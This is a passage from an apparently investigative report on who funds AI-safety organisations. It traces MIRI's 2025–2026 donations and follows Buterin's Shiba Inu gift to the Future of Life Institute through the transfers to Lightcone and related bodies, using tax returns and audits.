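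MIRI's 2025 fundraiser reached 57 percent of its goal. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports donations of $1,802,437, enough to collect the full match and bring the total to $3,402,437. More than two-thirds of the donations came in the last week of the year, including $582,427 on 31 December. MIRI still counts it as the best fundraiser in its history. It attributed part of the uncertainty before the fundraiser to falling cryptocurrency prices, because crypto donors had been generous in boom years.

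About 350 people gave, 195 of them for the first time. The other 155 supplied 62 percent of the money. MIRI had wondered whether its old supporters would pay for advocacy, and many evidently would. But the total would have covered less than three months of the 2026 budget.

Two much larger gifts followed. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraising goal. The donor is probably the Ethereum investor whom MIRI lists for 2026, since the amount falls within the range suggested by the investor's place in the list. Soon afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million.

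MIRI credits the $10 million to Moskovitz himself and does not mention Open Philanthropy, which by then had become Coefficient Giving. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by another AI safety group, confirms the name change. It is unclear whether the grantmaker's staff had any part in the decision. MIRI's donor list of 30 April 2026 does not name Moskovitz, and its Open Philanthropy total is too small to include his gift, so the list leaves out one of the largest donations MIRI has ever received.

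Moskovitz gave 61 percent of the $16.3 million that MIRI raised in the fundraiser and the weeks after it, and the 350 public donors gave 11 percent. Including that gift, he and Tuna have given about $25.9 million, if all of Open Philanthropy's money was theirs. Buterin and the three anonymous investors have given between $26 million and $26.5 million, if the $2.9 million came from the third investor. Thiel gave $1.6 million.

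MIRI says the new money roughly tripled its reserves. Its own figures would put them at about $26 million, or a little over three years of spending at the 2026 rate. It had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, but can now hire with more confidence.

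## Who funded the Future of Life Institute, and what did Buterin's Shiba Inu gift bring in?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) raised about $13.5 million in its first seven years, less than MIRI received from Open Philanthropy alone. In May 2021, Vitalik Buterin gave it tokens of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu (SHIB) worth $665.8 million on paper. Buterin thought FLI might get at most $25 million for them, but it got roughly $500 million.

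### Musk's pledge and the first grant round

FLI spent only $22,410 in 2014. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, with Elon Musk among the participants. Afterwards many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for more work on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". On 15 January FLI announced that Musk would give it $10 million for research grants. In the press release, reproduced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015), Musk said he agreed with the researchers. CSER, which Musk also advised, reported that applicants from any country could compete and that most of the money would go to technical research, with the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics (CSER, 2015).

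FLI set aside about $6 million of the pledge for a first round of grants. Nearly 300 teams applied. AI experts reviewed the applications, FLI invited the teams with the better ones to submit second proposals, and a panel met in late June 2015 to choose the winners. FLI funded 37 projects.

Open Philanthropy followed the round closely because it was the first attempt to pay mainstream academics to work on AI safety. Howie Lempel, one of its program officers, and Dario Amodei, then an adviser, read the first applications and decided that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. In May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. Its representatives attended the panel's meeting and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal in the panel's strongest group.

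The extra money also helped FLI deal with a condition on Musk's funding. Musk had capped his share at $6 million and required FLI to spread it evenly over three years, but applicants could ask for one, two or three years of funding. If FLI filled the first year's $2 million with projects, and $500,000 of that went to one-year projects, only $1.5 million would be due in each of the next two years, leaving $1 million of Musk's money unspent. Open Philanthropy's grant could cover the shorter projects. Open Philanthropy also suggested that some applicants spread their work over a longer period, and many agreed.

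Several of the winners, including Stuart Russell at Berkeley, proposed ways for a machine to learn what people value. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under human control and $1.5 million for a research centre to be run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge. It also says Musk's $10 million would pay for the 37 projects, which overstates his share by about $4 million.

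Two of the grants went to people at the other organizations covered here. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI won one for work on keeping superintelligent systems in line with human values. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reports a £1 million grant to CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. That grant was worth about $1.5 million at the time and must be the research-centre money. Some of the money MIRI and CSER received from FLI in those years therefore came from Musk and Open Philanthropy.

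Open Philanthropy was pleased with the round but published its complaints. FLI was both helping it judge the proposals and asking it for money, which gave FLI a reason to make the applications sound good. Before the second stage, FLI gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of the number of strong proposals, based on a poll of the reviewers. When Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied.

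They also worried about the size of the grants. FLI told finalists that requests under $100,000 had a better chance, and limited overheads to 15 percent. Some strong teams at leading institutions withdrew, possibly for these reasons, and deep learning was under-represented among the winners. In hindsight that looks like a serious gap, since deep learning soon took over the field.

### How much of the $10 million arrived?

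The January 2015 headlines saying that Elon Musk had "donated" $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) were premature. A notice on FLI's website, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015), also called the money a pledge. FLI now says that Musk provided "seed funding" for the grant programme and gives no amount.

Subtracting Open Philanthropy's published grants from FLI's contributions gives an upper limit on Musk's share.

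| Year | Contributions to FLI | Open Philanthropy's grants | All other donors, including Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $201,329 | none | $201,329 |
| 2015 | $2,106,459 | $1,186,000 | $920,459 |
| 2016 | $3,290,120 | $100,000 | $3,190,120 |
| 2017 | $2,304,798 | about $100,000 | about $2,205,000 |
| 2018 | $2,719,565 | $250,000 | $2,469,565 |
| 2019 | $2,382,596 | $100,000 | $2,282,596 |
| 2020 | $481,825 | $176,000 | $305,825 |
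| Total | $13,486,692 | about $1,912,000 | about $11,575,000 |

The contribution figures come from ProPublica. The 2017 grant is an estimate based on the EA Forum's figure of $1.9 million for Open Philanthropy's total and the $1,812,000 sum of the other five grants. The table places each grant in the year it was awarded, but FLI may not have booked the 2018 grant that way because it covered two years.

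The whole $10 million could have passed through FLI's accounts only if all other donors except Open Philanthropy gave less than $1.6 million in total over seven years. Those donors include Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $500,000, though perhaps not all of it before 2021. The remaining donors would then have given only a small sum, which is possible.

The pattern over time also suggests a large donor paying in instalments. The last column stays above $2 million from 2016 to 2019, then falls to about $306,000. The first year fits less well, because Musk's terms allotted $2 million to each year of the round, yet all the other donors together gave less than half of that in 2015. Either most of his first instalment came late, or some of the money went to the researchers without passing through FLI.

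Musk very likely paid the $6 million for the first round. FLI had promised the money to the research teams, and it spent $9.4 million between 2015 and 2018, while Open Philanthropy's grants for those years came to about $1.6 million. Otherwise, some other donor must have given FLI millions of dollars without anyone mentioning it. The only evidence that Musk paid the other $4 million is that the figures in the table leave room for it.

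It is also unclear how Musk's $10 million reached FLI. InfluenceWatch lists both the Musk Foundation and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which sponsors donor-advised funds, among FLI's funders. From 2002 to 2018 the Musk Foundation gave about $25 million directly to charities and about $75 million through donor-advised funds. OpenAI, which Musk co-founded in December 2015, received $10 million of the direct money. If FLI had received its $10 million directly, it would have taken two-thirds of the remaining $15 million or so. At least some of FLI's money therefore probably came through a donor-advised fund, and the Musk Foundation's Form 990-PF would not list FLI as the recipient of that portion.

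### A small charity with cautious supporters

Open Philanthropy kept supporting FLI after the grant round, but with much smaller sums. In March 2016 it gave $100,000 towards a year's running costs. FLI wanted about $150,000 for a two-person news team, at least $150,000 for another AI safety conference, and about $100,000 for a campaign to persuade universities and towns not to invest in companies that make new nuclear weapons.

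Open Philanthropy thought highly of the conferences. Based on what FLI had published so far, it doubted that the news team would improve press coverage of AI, and it thought that a successful weapons campaign would have little effect on nuclear policy. It also thought FLI could probably have raised the money from other donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. Many of the movement's members consider AI one of the greatest risks to humanity.

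In 2020, Open Philanthropy's $176,000 made up more than a third of FLI's income. FLI spent only $468,809 that year and reported no salaries on any return before 2021. It had $2.4 million in net assets, about five years of spending at that rate, so it wasn't short of money when Buterin's gift arrived.

### Why did Buterin have half of all the Shiba Inu?

Shiba Inu is a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mostly because of a joke and the attention it attracts. Someone using the name Ryoshi created it in August 2020 with a supply of one quadrillion tokens and sent half of them, 500 trillion, to Buterin. Ryoshi didn't need his permission, because the address of Buterin's Ethereum wallet was public and anyone can send tokens to a public address.

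Ryoshi and Buterin have explained this differently. In the "woofpaper", a parody of the technical papers that usually introduce a new cryptocurrency, Ryoshi wrote that "there is no greatness without vulnerability" (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021, *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?*). Ryoshi said the coin would survive as long as Buterin didn't sell.

*Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest* (Malwa, 2026) reports that Buterin thought the developers wanted to advertise that he owned half the supply and so make their coin the next Dogecoin, the original dog-themed cryptocurrency. Both accounts may be true. Buyers could treat Buterin's holding as an endorsement, and half of the supply was off the market, though only as long as he left the tokens alone.

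The price shot up in the spring of 2021. Buterin later recalled that his dog coins had a "book value" of more than $1 billion, which is far too low for the whole holding. The 50 trillion SHIB he gave to an Indian charity were worth about $1 billion in mid-May, so 500 trillion would have been worth about $10 billion. *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate*, a timeline on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the peak value of all his meme tokens at about $13 billion.

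Buterin expected the bubble to burst and wanted to get rid of the tokens first. He had split the secret number that controlled the wallet into two parts. One was on a piece of paper in his backpack and the other was in a closet in Canada, so he phoned his stepmother and asked her to read out its 78 digits. He then added the two numbers together, which let him move the tokens.

He then did several things with them:

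- He sold what he could for ETH and gave most of the proceeds away. GiveWell received 13,292 ETH, and MIRI received the 1,050 ETH described earlier.
- He sent about 50 trillion SHIB to CryptoRelief, a fund that Sandeep Nailwal had organized to buy oxygen and other medical supplies for India during its worst wave of COVID-19.
- He sent a similar amount to FLI.
- He destroyed about 410 trillion by sending them to an address that nobody can open, according to U.Today's *Vitalik Buterin Unveils What He Did With 500 Trillion SHIB*.

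Buterin says he split what was left after his sales in half between CryptoRelief and FLI, though the halves may not have been exactly equal. After news of the gifts, SHIB's total market value was $7.6 billion, and there were about 500 trillion tokens outside Buterin's original holding, which works out to about 0.0015 cents per token. At that price, $665.8 million would buy about 44 trillion tokens. Adding the 50 trillion for CryptoRelief and the 410 trillion that Buterin destroyed gives 504 trillion, which is close to the 500 trillion he started with, given how rough these figures are.

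FLI had won Buterin over with a plan that covered every major threat to humanity's survival, including engineered diseases and nuclear war, as well as work on peace and on what he called "pro-epistemics" (roughly, helping people know what is true). He came to regret how FLI used the money after it turned to political campaigning.

### What happened to the price?

SHIB fell by 33 percent after the gift to CryptoRelief, and its total market value dropped by almost $4 billion. Other coins that Buterin had given away fell further, with Akita Inu losing 44 percent and Dogelon Mars 57 percent. Some owners of the coins were furious with him, and others were proud that a joke coin had paid for oxygen. Nailwal told SHIB's holders not to worry and promised to act responsibly.

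McGregor and colleagues also spoke to Kris Marszalek, head of the exchange Crypto.com, who warned that CryptoRelief would probably raise much less than its tokens' paper value because there were too few buyers to absorb all 50 trillion. He advised the fund to sell slowly. FLI had almost as many tokens to sell.

A quoted price comes from the latest trades, which may involve only a few thousand dollars, so it is a poor guide to what a buyer would pay for 9 percent of all the tokens in circulation. Many small cryptocurrencies trade through automated pools that hold two currencies, such as ETH and SHIB, and set the price by the ratio between them. Each sale of SHIB adds SHIB to the pool and removes ETH, which lowers the price for the next sale.

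In the most common kind of pool, a person who sells tokens with a quoted value of V into a pool containing ETH worth R receives:

R × V ÷ (R + V)

If the pool held $25 million of ETH and FLI sold all $665.8 million of its SHIB at once, FLI would receive $24.1 million, less than 4 cents per dollar of paper value. Selling ten times as many tokens would bring in only $0.8 million more, because nobody can take out more ETH than the pool contains.

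Buterin gave a simpler reason for his low expectations. AMBCrypto's *How Shiba Inu ‘outperformed’ Vitalik Buterin’s expectations* (2024) quotes him saying he thought SHIB "would surely drop 100x in a few days" and that FLI could cash out "at most like $10-25m". A hundredfold fall would have cut the $665.8 million to less than $7 million, so he was allowing for some quick selling.

He was wrong because the price recovered and the charities didn't sell everything at once. Waiting gave new buyers time to come in, and SHIB reached its all-time high in October 2021. CryptoRelief hired a trading firm called Wintermute to sell its tokens in stages for USDC, a dollar stablecoin. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news, puts the proceeds at about $463.9 million.

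The cash that FLI now runs on came from people who bought SHIB hoping its price would rise, and most of them surely had no idea where their money was going. Buterin had paid nothing for the tokens, and if he had left them in his wallet, they would probably never have become money for anyone.

### What FLI's 2021 return shows

FLI reported contributions of $670,530,459 for 2021. If $665.8 million of that was Buterin's gift, other donors gave about $4.7 million, nearly ten times the total FLI raised in 2020.

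FLI also reported a loss of $123,558,439 on sales of assets, meaning that it sold them for that much less than their recorded value. A charity records donated property at what it was worth when received. If a donor gives tokens worth $100 and the charity later sells them for $80, it records a $100 contribution and a $20 loss.

If all of that loss came from the SHIB and FLI had sold every token by the end of the year, the gift brought in $542.2 million, or 81 cents for each dollar of paper value. That is surprisingly high, given that experts thought the market was too thin.

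FLI may have kept some of the tokens into 2022, when it lost another $90 million on sales. If that loss also came from selling those tokens, the proceeds were about $452 million. But FLI could instead have exchanged its SHIB for ETH in 2021 and lost money when ETH fell. The gift therefore probably brought in between $450 million and $540 million.

The rest of the 2021 return is consistent with this. FLI's net assets rose from $2,360,211 at the start of the year to $537,063,467 at the end, after it spent $16.1 million. It had also begun to pay its officers, although the only one paid that year, Anthony Aguirre, received just $62,118.

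### Did FLI get $500 million, or only part of it?

In March 2026 Buterin wrote on X that the recipients of the gift had cashed out about $500 million. News sites disagreed about what he meant. Malwa reported that FLI alone had raised roughly $500 million and that CryptoRelief had raised a similar amount from its half. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* also applied the figure to FLI. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From Future of Life Institute* (2026), however, reported that the two charities had converted nearly $500 million between them. U.Today wrote that Buterin had converted the tokens himself.

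FLI's tax return shows that it had $537.1 million at the end of 2021, up from $2.4 million a year earlier, so $500 million can't be the total for FLI and CryptoRelief combined. Including CryptoRelief's $463.9 million, the two charities raised about $900 million to $1 billion from tokens that Buterin had expected to become almost worthless.

Buterin had expected FLI to get 1.5 to 4 percent of the tokens' paper value, and it got at least two-thirds. FLI calls the gift "unconditional", so it had no obligation to return the excess or ask him how to use it. But he chose FLI when he thought the gift would be worth no more than $25 million. If he had expected $500 million, he might have made the same choice, or he might have divided the tokens among more charities or attached conditions. So Buterin did not decide to make FLI one of the richest organizations working on AI risk, though his gift had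 that effect.

### When did people find out?

CryptoRelief's half of the gift made international news within a day, but FLI's half did not. McGregor and colleagues wrote about the Indian fund at length on 13 May 2021 and did not mention FLI. A list of Buterin's gifts that circulated on Twitter that week included GiveWell, MIRI, CryptoRelief and the Charter Cities Institute, a charity that promotes new cities with their own rules, but not FLI.

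FLI acknowledged the gift by early July, without giving its size. *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) announced a $25 million programme of grants over several years to reduce existential risk, meaning the danger of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. FLI credited the programme to "the generosity of cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin and the Shiba Inu community". The $25 million was less than 5 percent of what FLI had at the end of that year, but it happened to match the top of Buterin's guess, so a reader could easily have taken it for the whole gift.

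FLI may not have known in July how much it would eventually raise, since it could still have had much of the selling to do. It knew by the time it filed its 2021 return. An American charity that uses the full extension has until mid-November of the following year to file, so the $670.5 million figure was probably public by around the end of 2022, without Buterin's name beside it.

Few people seem to have noticed the figure until 2024, when Politico reported that FLI had received SHIB worth $665 million. AMBCrypto called it a surprising discovery. Buterin confirmed the story on X and said he had expected the tokens to bring in $25 million at most.

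## Where did the Shiba Inu money go?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had $537.1 million at the end of 2021 and $11.6 million a year later. It spent only a small part of the difference on its own work and lost $151 million on investments. At least $190 million, and probably about twice that, went to related organizations. One of them, the Lightcone Foundation, now pays almost all of FLI's costs.

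### How $537 million became $11.6 million

FLI's 2022 tax return accounts for most of the fall in its net assets. ProPublica lists revenue of minus $85.6 million and expenses of $379.0 million, a loss of $464.7 million. Net assets fell by $525.5 million, which leaves about $61 million unexplained.

The revenue line on a Form 990 tax return includes a loss on an investment only when the organization sells the investment. Accounting rules also count a fall in the value of investments the organization still holds, known as an unrealized loss. A short reconciliation near the end of the form covers the difference, with a separate line for unrealized gains and losses.

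FLI's accounts combine losses on sales with unrealized losses. Its *Statements of Financial Position*, which cover 2022 and 2023, report a $150,826,323 loss on investments in 2022. Subtracting the $90,006,069 lost on sales leaves an unrealized loss of $60,820,254. That is $9,430 more than the gap, but the tax return also lists $9,429 more in expenses than the accounts do, so the two records agree to within a dollar.

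| FLI in 2022 | Amount (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of the year | $537.1 million |
| Donations, dividends and interest | +$4.4 million |
| Grants to other organizations | −$372.7 million |
| FLI's own programmes and administration | −$6.3 million |
| Losses on investments that it sold | −$90.0 million |
| Unrealized losses | −$60.8 million |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $11.6 million |

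The two losses came to 28 percent of what FLI had in January. American shares fell by about a fifth that year, so FLI probably held some of its money in something riskier, such as cryptocurrency, which fell much further. By December FLI held only $28,400 in digital assets.

FLI also had only $11.4 million of investments left by then. Those could hardly have lost $60.8 million, since they would have had to fall by more than four-fifths. Most of the unrealized loss was probably on investments that FLI gave away. If it gave Lightcone some shares that had dropped in value since January, it would have recorded the drop without selling them.

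### Who received the $372.7 million?

Kindora, a database of charity filings, lists 24 grants from FLI to American organizations, with their purposes, but the years are wrong. It dates the grant that set up Lightcone to 2025, although Lightcone reported the money on its return for 2022. Grantable, a similar database, lists three grants in 2021, five in 2022, four in 2023 and twelve in 2024, which makes it possible to date each one.

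Grantable names eleven of the 2024 grants, and a $15,000 grant to a group called Metagov brings the average to the figure it gives for that year. It also reports that FLI's giving fell by 29.7 percent from 2023 to 2024, which puts the 2023 total at about $8.9 million. Only one set of four among the remaining grants adds up to that. Kindora puts three others in a separate, earlier year, which must be 2021. That leaves five for 2022:

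- $162,587,667 to establish the Lightcone Foundation
- $25,025,000 to establish and fund the Future of Life Foundation
- $2,950,000 to the Improve the News Foundation, a related organization that works on free access to unbiased news
- $1,113,685 to the Biocomplexity Survival Alliance, to launch a conservation project called Wise Ancestors
- $161,865 to Good Ventures, for fellowships in machine learning

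The last grant is small but odd, because Good Ventures' money had supported FLI for years through Open Philanthropy.

These five grants total $191.8 million, which leaves $180.9 million without a named recipient. Both databases draw on a schedule that covers only American organizations, so the rest probably went abroad. The most likely recipient is Future of Life Institute Europe. Siviq's copy of Lightcone's 2022 return lists it as a related organization with an address in Geneva and "grantmaking" as its activity, and it is the only related organization listed outside the United States.

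This is an inference from missing evidence, and FLI's tax return would not settle it, because it reports foreign grants only by region. But a gift of that size to an unrelated foreign charity would have been far larger than anything else FLI has given to outsiders, and hard to keep quiet.

If the money went to Geneva, FLI transferred about $368 million to the three new bodies in 2022. Apart from those transfers and a smaller one to Lightcone in 2023, it spent about $100 million from 2021 to 2025. It lost about one and a half times that amount on investments in 2022 alone.

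The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) refers to "a major organizational restructuring" but does not mention Lightcone or the Future of Life Foundation. It puts the year's spending on FLI's activities at $4.4 million, but the accounts show spending of $6.3 million even without grants.

The annual report also describes five grants, each with an "amount recommended". Only the grant to Wise Ancestors matches one on the tax return's list of American grants. The others are $1 million each to the Foresight Institute in San Francisco and the University of Cambridge (for CSER), $450,000 to the University of California at Berkeley and $170,000 to the University of Southern California. Cambridge would not appear on a list of American recipients, but the other three should.

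The word "recommended" suggests that the money came from a donor-advised fund. FLI gave the Silicon Valley Community Foundation $10 million in 2021 for charitable work supporting FLI's mission, and Lightcone put the same amount into a fund there in 2022. The community foundation probably made the four grants on FLI's advice.

### Who runs the related organizations?

Lightcone's 2022 return describes the group as it was when the money was transferred. The amounts below come from that return and the later filings that Kindora and Cause IQ have copied.

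| Organization | Legal home | Activity | Money on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Pennsylvania | Research, education and grantmaking | $11.6 million at the end of 2022 |
| Lightcone Foundation | Nevada | Grantmaking | $147.7 million at the end of 2022 |
| Future of Life Foundation | California | Research and grantmaking | $25.0 million at the end of 2022 |
| Future of Life Institute Europe | Switzerland | Grantmaking | Probably most of the unlisted $180.9 million |
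| Improve the News Foundation | Delaware | Access to unbiased news | $16.3 million received from FLI and Lightcone, 2021 to 2024 |
| Beneficial AI Foundation | Delaware | Making AI beneficial | $1.9 million received from Lightcone, 2023 and 2024 |
| Civil Liberties Foundation | Delaware | Civil liberties | $40,000 received from Lightcone |
| Social AI Research Institute | Delaware | Research | No grant listed |

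Lightcone received its starting money as $112.6 million in publicly traded securities and $50.0 million in cash. By the end of the year it had invested nearly everything. Besides its listed securities, it held $6.5 million in hedge funds and $11.6 million in stakes in private companies, which the return does not name.

Lightcone had no employees. Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark each reported one hour of work a week for Lightcone and 39 for related organizations. Jaan Tallinn, the fourth director, reported six minutes a week for Lightcone. The return lists only one of the four as independent. FLI's fifth director, Victoria Krakovna, was not on Lightcone's board.

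The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) also had no staff at first. It received its $25,025,000 in 2022, earned $10,877 in interest and spent nothing, according to Cause IQ's *Future of Life Foundation* page. Aguirre was its president and Chita-Tegmark its treasurer. Its stated aim is to develop and support institutions that steer powerful technology towards good ends.

The group has grown since then. The Future of Life Institute's audit for 2025 lists seven other organizations with Aguirre on their boards. Besides FLF, Lightcone and the European body, they are Future of Life Asia, Future of Life Action and Research, the Windfall Trust, and Wise Ancestors, the conservation project that FLI helped launch in 2022.

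The organizations also pay one another's bills. At the end of 2025, FLF owed FLI $959,308 for payroll and other costs, and FLI owed FLF $430,343 for consulting fees.

In 2022, FLI paid Tegmark $466,421, Aguirre $391,144 and Chita-Tegmark $91,827. On the next two tax returns, Tegmark's pay ($409,755, then $457,840) comes from a related organization instead of FLI. These sums are small compared with the amounts that moved between the charities, but three of the people who decided where the gift would go also began to draw pay from the group.

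### Did a tax rule cause the split?

No document explains why FLI divided its money. The public-support test is a plausible reason for part of the arrangement.

Buterin's gift made it almost impossible for FLI to show broad public support. FLI's donations and investment income from 2017 to 2021 came to about $681 million, so under the 2 percent limit it could count only $13.6 million from any one private donor. If all the other gifts counted in full, they would add about $12.6 million. The total would be less than 4 percent of FLI's support, below even the 10 percent minimum.

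The rules sometimes allow a charity to leave an unusually large and unexpected gift out of the public support test. This would have helped FLI only for a while, because the test also counts investment income as support that does not come from the public. In 2022, FLI received $21,898 in donations and $4.4 million in dividends and interest.

As a private foundation, FLI would have had to pay tax on its investment income and give away or spend about 5 percent of its assets each year, or roughly $27 million based on its assets at the end of 2021. It would also have had to stop lobbying, which a tax on private foundations effectively bans. That would have been a serious loss, because FLI was by then campaigning over the EU's AI Act.

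Supporting organizations avoid all this, and Type II ones have no minimum payout, but every supporting organization needs another charity to support. Lightcone's 2022 return lists FLI as a Type II supporting organization, and Grantable gives its mission as "to support the Future of Life Foundation" (FLF). FLF did not exist before 2022, so FLI cannot have held this status for long when it gave the money away.

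Oddly, FLF had about $25 million, yet its formal supporters were an established institute and a foundation with almost $150 million. Lightcone can also support FLF without giving it money. In its return, Lightcone explained that its $10 million grant to a donor-advised fund supported FLF because the two had the same mission. It has since described its grants to FLI as support for FLF's mission too.

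FLF claims to be a publicly supported charity, although one donor provided all its money in 2022. A new charity does not have to pass the public support test in its first five years, a period that ends with 2026 for FLF. Its later returns will show whether it has found other donors or relies on an exception to the test.

The tax rule would explain why the group needed FLF, but not why it needed Lightcone, since FLI could have become a supporting organization and kept all its money. FLI's directors may have wanted to protect the savings from lawsuits against FLI, which campaigns, or to stop one organization from spending them all. Both are ordinary reasons for a charity to hold its investments separately, but there is no direct evidence for either.

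### How the money comes back

FLI gave away so much in 2022 that it soon needed some of it back.

| Year | Lightcone's grants to FLI | Gifts from everyone else | FLI's net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | none | $21,898 | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4,250,000 | $624,714 | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21,050,000 | $86,620 | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $45,197,838 | $36,821 | $4.3 million |
| Total | $70,497,838 | $770,053 | |

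In 2023 FLI gave Lightcone $6,511,558, probably the last part of the transfer begun the year before, and Lightcone gave FLI $4.25 million. FLI reported $9.2 million in grants to charities that year, and 94 percent of it went to Lightcone and the Improve the News Foundation, which received $2.1 million. The total is therefore a very poor measure of FLI's generosity to other groups.

Other donors supply very little of FLI's budget. InfluenceWatch, citing FLI's entry in the EU register, reports that one person gave $600,000 in 2023, so everyone else gave less than $25,000 that year. In 2025, the gifts from all donors except Lightcone would have covered about seven hours of FLI's spending.

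At first Lightcone paid the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in investments, which FLI sold when it needed cash. Its 2024 accounts show $18.6 million from such sales. The 2025 audit shows no gifts of investments, so that year's $45.2 million seems to have arrived in cash. At the end of 2025, FLI's net assets would have lasted about five weeks at the rate it had been spending.

FLI therefore depends on Lightcone's directors, who in 2022 were also four of FLI's five directors. The board that oversees FLI's staff also controls its funding, so the institute is independent of outside donors but has little protection if those directors make a mistake.

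Lightcone funds the rest of the group as well. Kindora's misdated list shows nine grants from 2023 and 2024, which come to $46.0 million:

- $25.3 million to FLI
- $10.75 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation
- $8.0 million to the Improve the News Foundation
- $1.9 million to the Beneficial AI Foundation
- $40,000 to the Civil Liberties Foundation

All the recipients except the community foundation are related organizations, and Lightcone stated in its 2022 return that it "closely advises and monitors" how the community foundation distributes its money. None of Lightcone's listed grants went directly to a charity outside the group, unless the community foundation counts as one.

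Even so, Lightcone's assets grew from $147.7 million to $174.4 million in two years. The later figure is from Kindora and is almost certainly for the end of 2024. Lightcone gave away $46 million over the same period, so investment gains and new gifts, including the $6.5 million from FLI, must have brought in about $73 million. Share prices rose strongly in both years, so investment gains could account for most of that.

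It gave FLI $45.2 million in 2025, about a quarter of those assets. At that rate, with no further gains or gifts, it would run out of money in less than four years, even if it made no other grants. Any money in Geneva would extend that. FLI seems to have begun spending Buterin's gift itself rather than just the income from it.

### What does FLI spend it on?

FLI's spending was fairly steady in 2023 and 2024 and then rose to more than two and a half times its previous level.

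| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to charities | $9,199,231 | $7,262,618 | $26,723,738 |
| Marketing and communications | $960,938 | $1,861,938 | $5,794,889 |
| Payroll | $2,588,551 | $3,563,277 | $5,018,628 |
| Legal and professional fees | $1,903,783 | $2,032,368 | $4,367,086 |
| Contracts and awards | $657,760 | $1,185,295 | $1,998,920 |
| Travel and events | $490,601 | $854,702 | $1,721,781 |
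| Everything else | $516,848 | $638,853 | $566,720 |
| Total | $16,317,712 | $17,399,051 | $46,191,762 |

Grants account for most of the increase. The audit does not list the 2025 recipients, and FLI's tax return for that year may not be due until November 2026, so it is unclear how much of the $26.7 million went to outside groups rather than related ones. That split can greatly change how the total should be interpreted, as it did in 2023.

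The 2024 grants are better documented, and most of them went to outside organizations. FLI gave $2.5 million through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation to several groups: Encode, which campaigns on AI policy; Tarbell, which supports journalists who cover AI; The Elders, a group of former world leaders; the Collective Intelligence Project; and universities studying the consequences of nuclear war. It also gave $1.5 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence and $750,000 to the Federation of American Scientists to study how AI affects global risks.

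Smaller grants that year included $619,861 for more research on nuclear war and $365,000 for work with the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, the Berkeley centre founded by Stuart Russell. Wise Ancestors received another $169,000 for conservation.

FLI's own programmes have also grown. In 2022 it had 19 staff besides its board, and it ran a screenwriting competition and a $100,000 contest for hopeful visions of 2045. It also gave awards to eight people who had helped discover or explain nuclear winter, the long global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. Since then the fastest growth has been in marketing and communications. In 2025 FLI spent six times as much on them as in 2023, and slightly more than it spent on payroll.

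None of these accounts lists lobbying separately. The only published breakdown is in the 2022 annual report, which puts staff costs for advocacy in Europe at 10 percent of its $4.4 million and in the United States at 5 percent, or about $660,000 altogether. FLI reported that it had advised on the EU's AI Act, a US bill on preparing for global catastrophes, and the AI risk guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency.

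FLI claims an "instrumental role" in making the EU's AI Act cover general-purpose systems such as GPT-3. FLI says the Slovenian presidency of the EU had proposed to leave these systems out, and that the French presidency added requirements for their developers to the draft in May 2022. Many others were also lobbying on the act, so the order of events does not show how much difference FLI made.

American law also defines lobbying more narrowly than most people do. For a charity, it mainly means urging legislators or the public to support or oppose particular legislation. Charities can choose to follow a spending limit, which for a charity of FLI's present size is $1 million a year. If FLI follows it, almost all of the $5.8 million it spent on marketing and communications in 2025 must have gone to things the law does not count as lobbying, such as advertisements about the dangers of AI that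 don't mention a bill. The distinction may not matter much to a donor who dislikes political campaigning.

### Buterin's objection

CryptoPotato and MEXC reported that Vitalik Buterin publicly distanced himself from FLI in March 2026. He objected that FLI had turned to political campaigning and away from the broad plan that won him over in 2021, which ranged from engineered diseases to helping people know what is true.

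The accounts give him some support. None of FLI's 24 listed American grants from 2021 to 2024 mentions pandemics or engineered diseases in its stated purpose, though some of the money sent abroad or through donor-advised funds may have paid for such work. FLI's spending on marketing and communications also rose sharply in 2025, the last full year before he spoke.

Some money still went to the rest of the plan. The Improve the News Foundation, whose grants were for "improved truth-finding tools" and a better "informational ecosystem", received $16.3 million from FLI and Lightcone between 2021 and 2024. That is about three times what FLI gave directly to all the unrelated American charities on its list in those years, excluding the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. FLI also kept paying for research on nuclear war. Only three of the listed grants are described as being for advocacy, and they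 total $180,000, though Encode's share of the 2024 money would raise that.

Most of the evidence for a change of direction before 2025 is in how FLI's own staff spent their time, which the grant lists do not record. For 2025, the evidence depends heavily on who received the $26.7 million.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) states on its finances page that Buterin has "no formal or informal role in our decision-making". FLI was already calling the gift "unconditional" in its 2022 annual report, published in October 2023, before his criticism.

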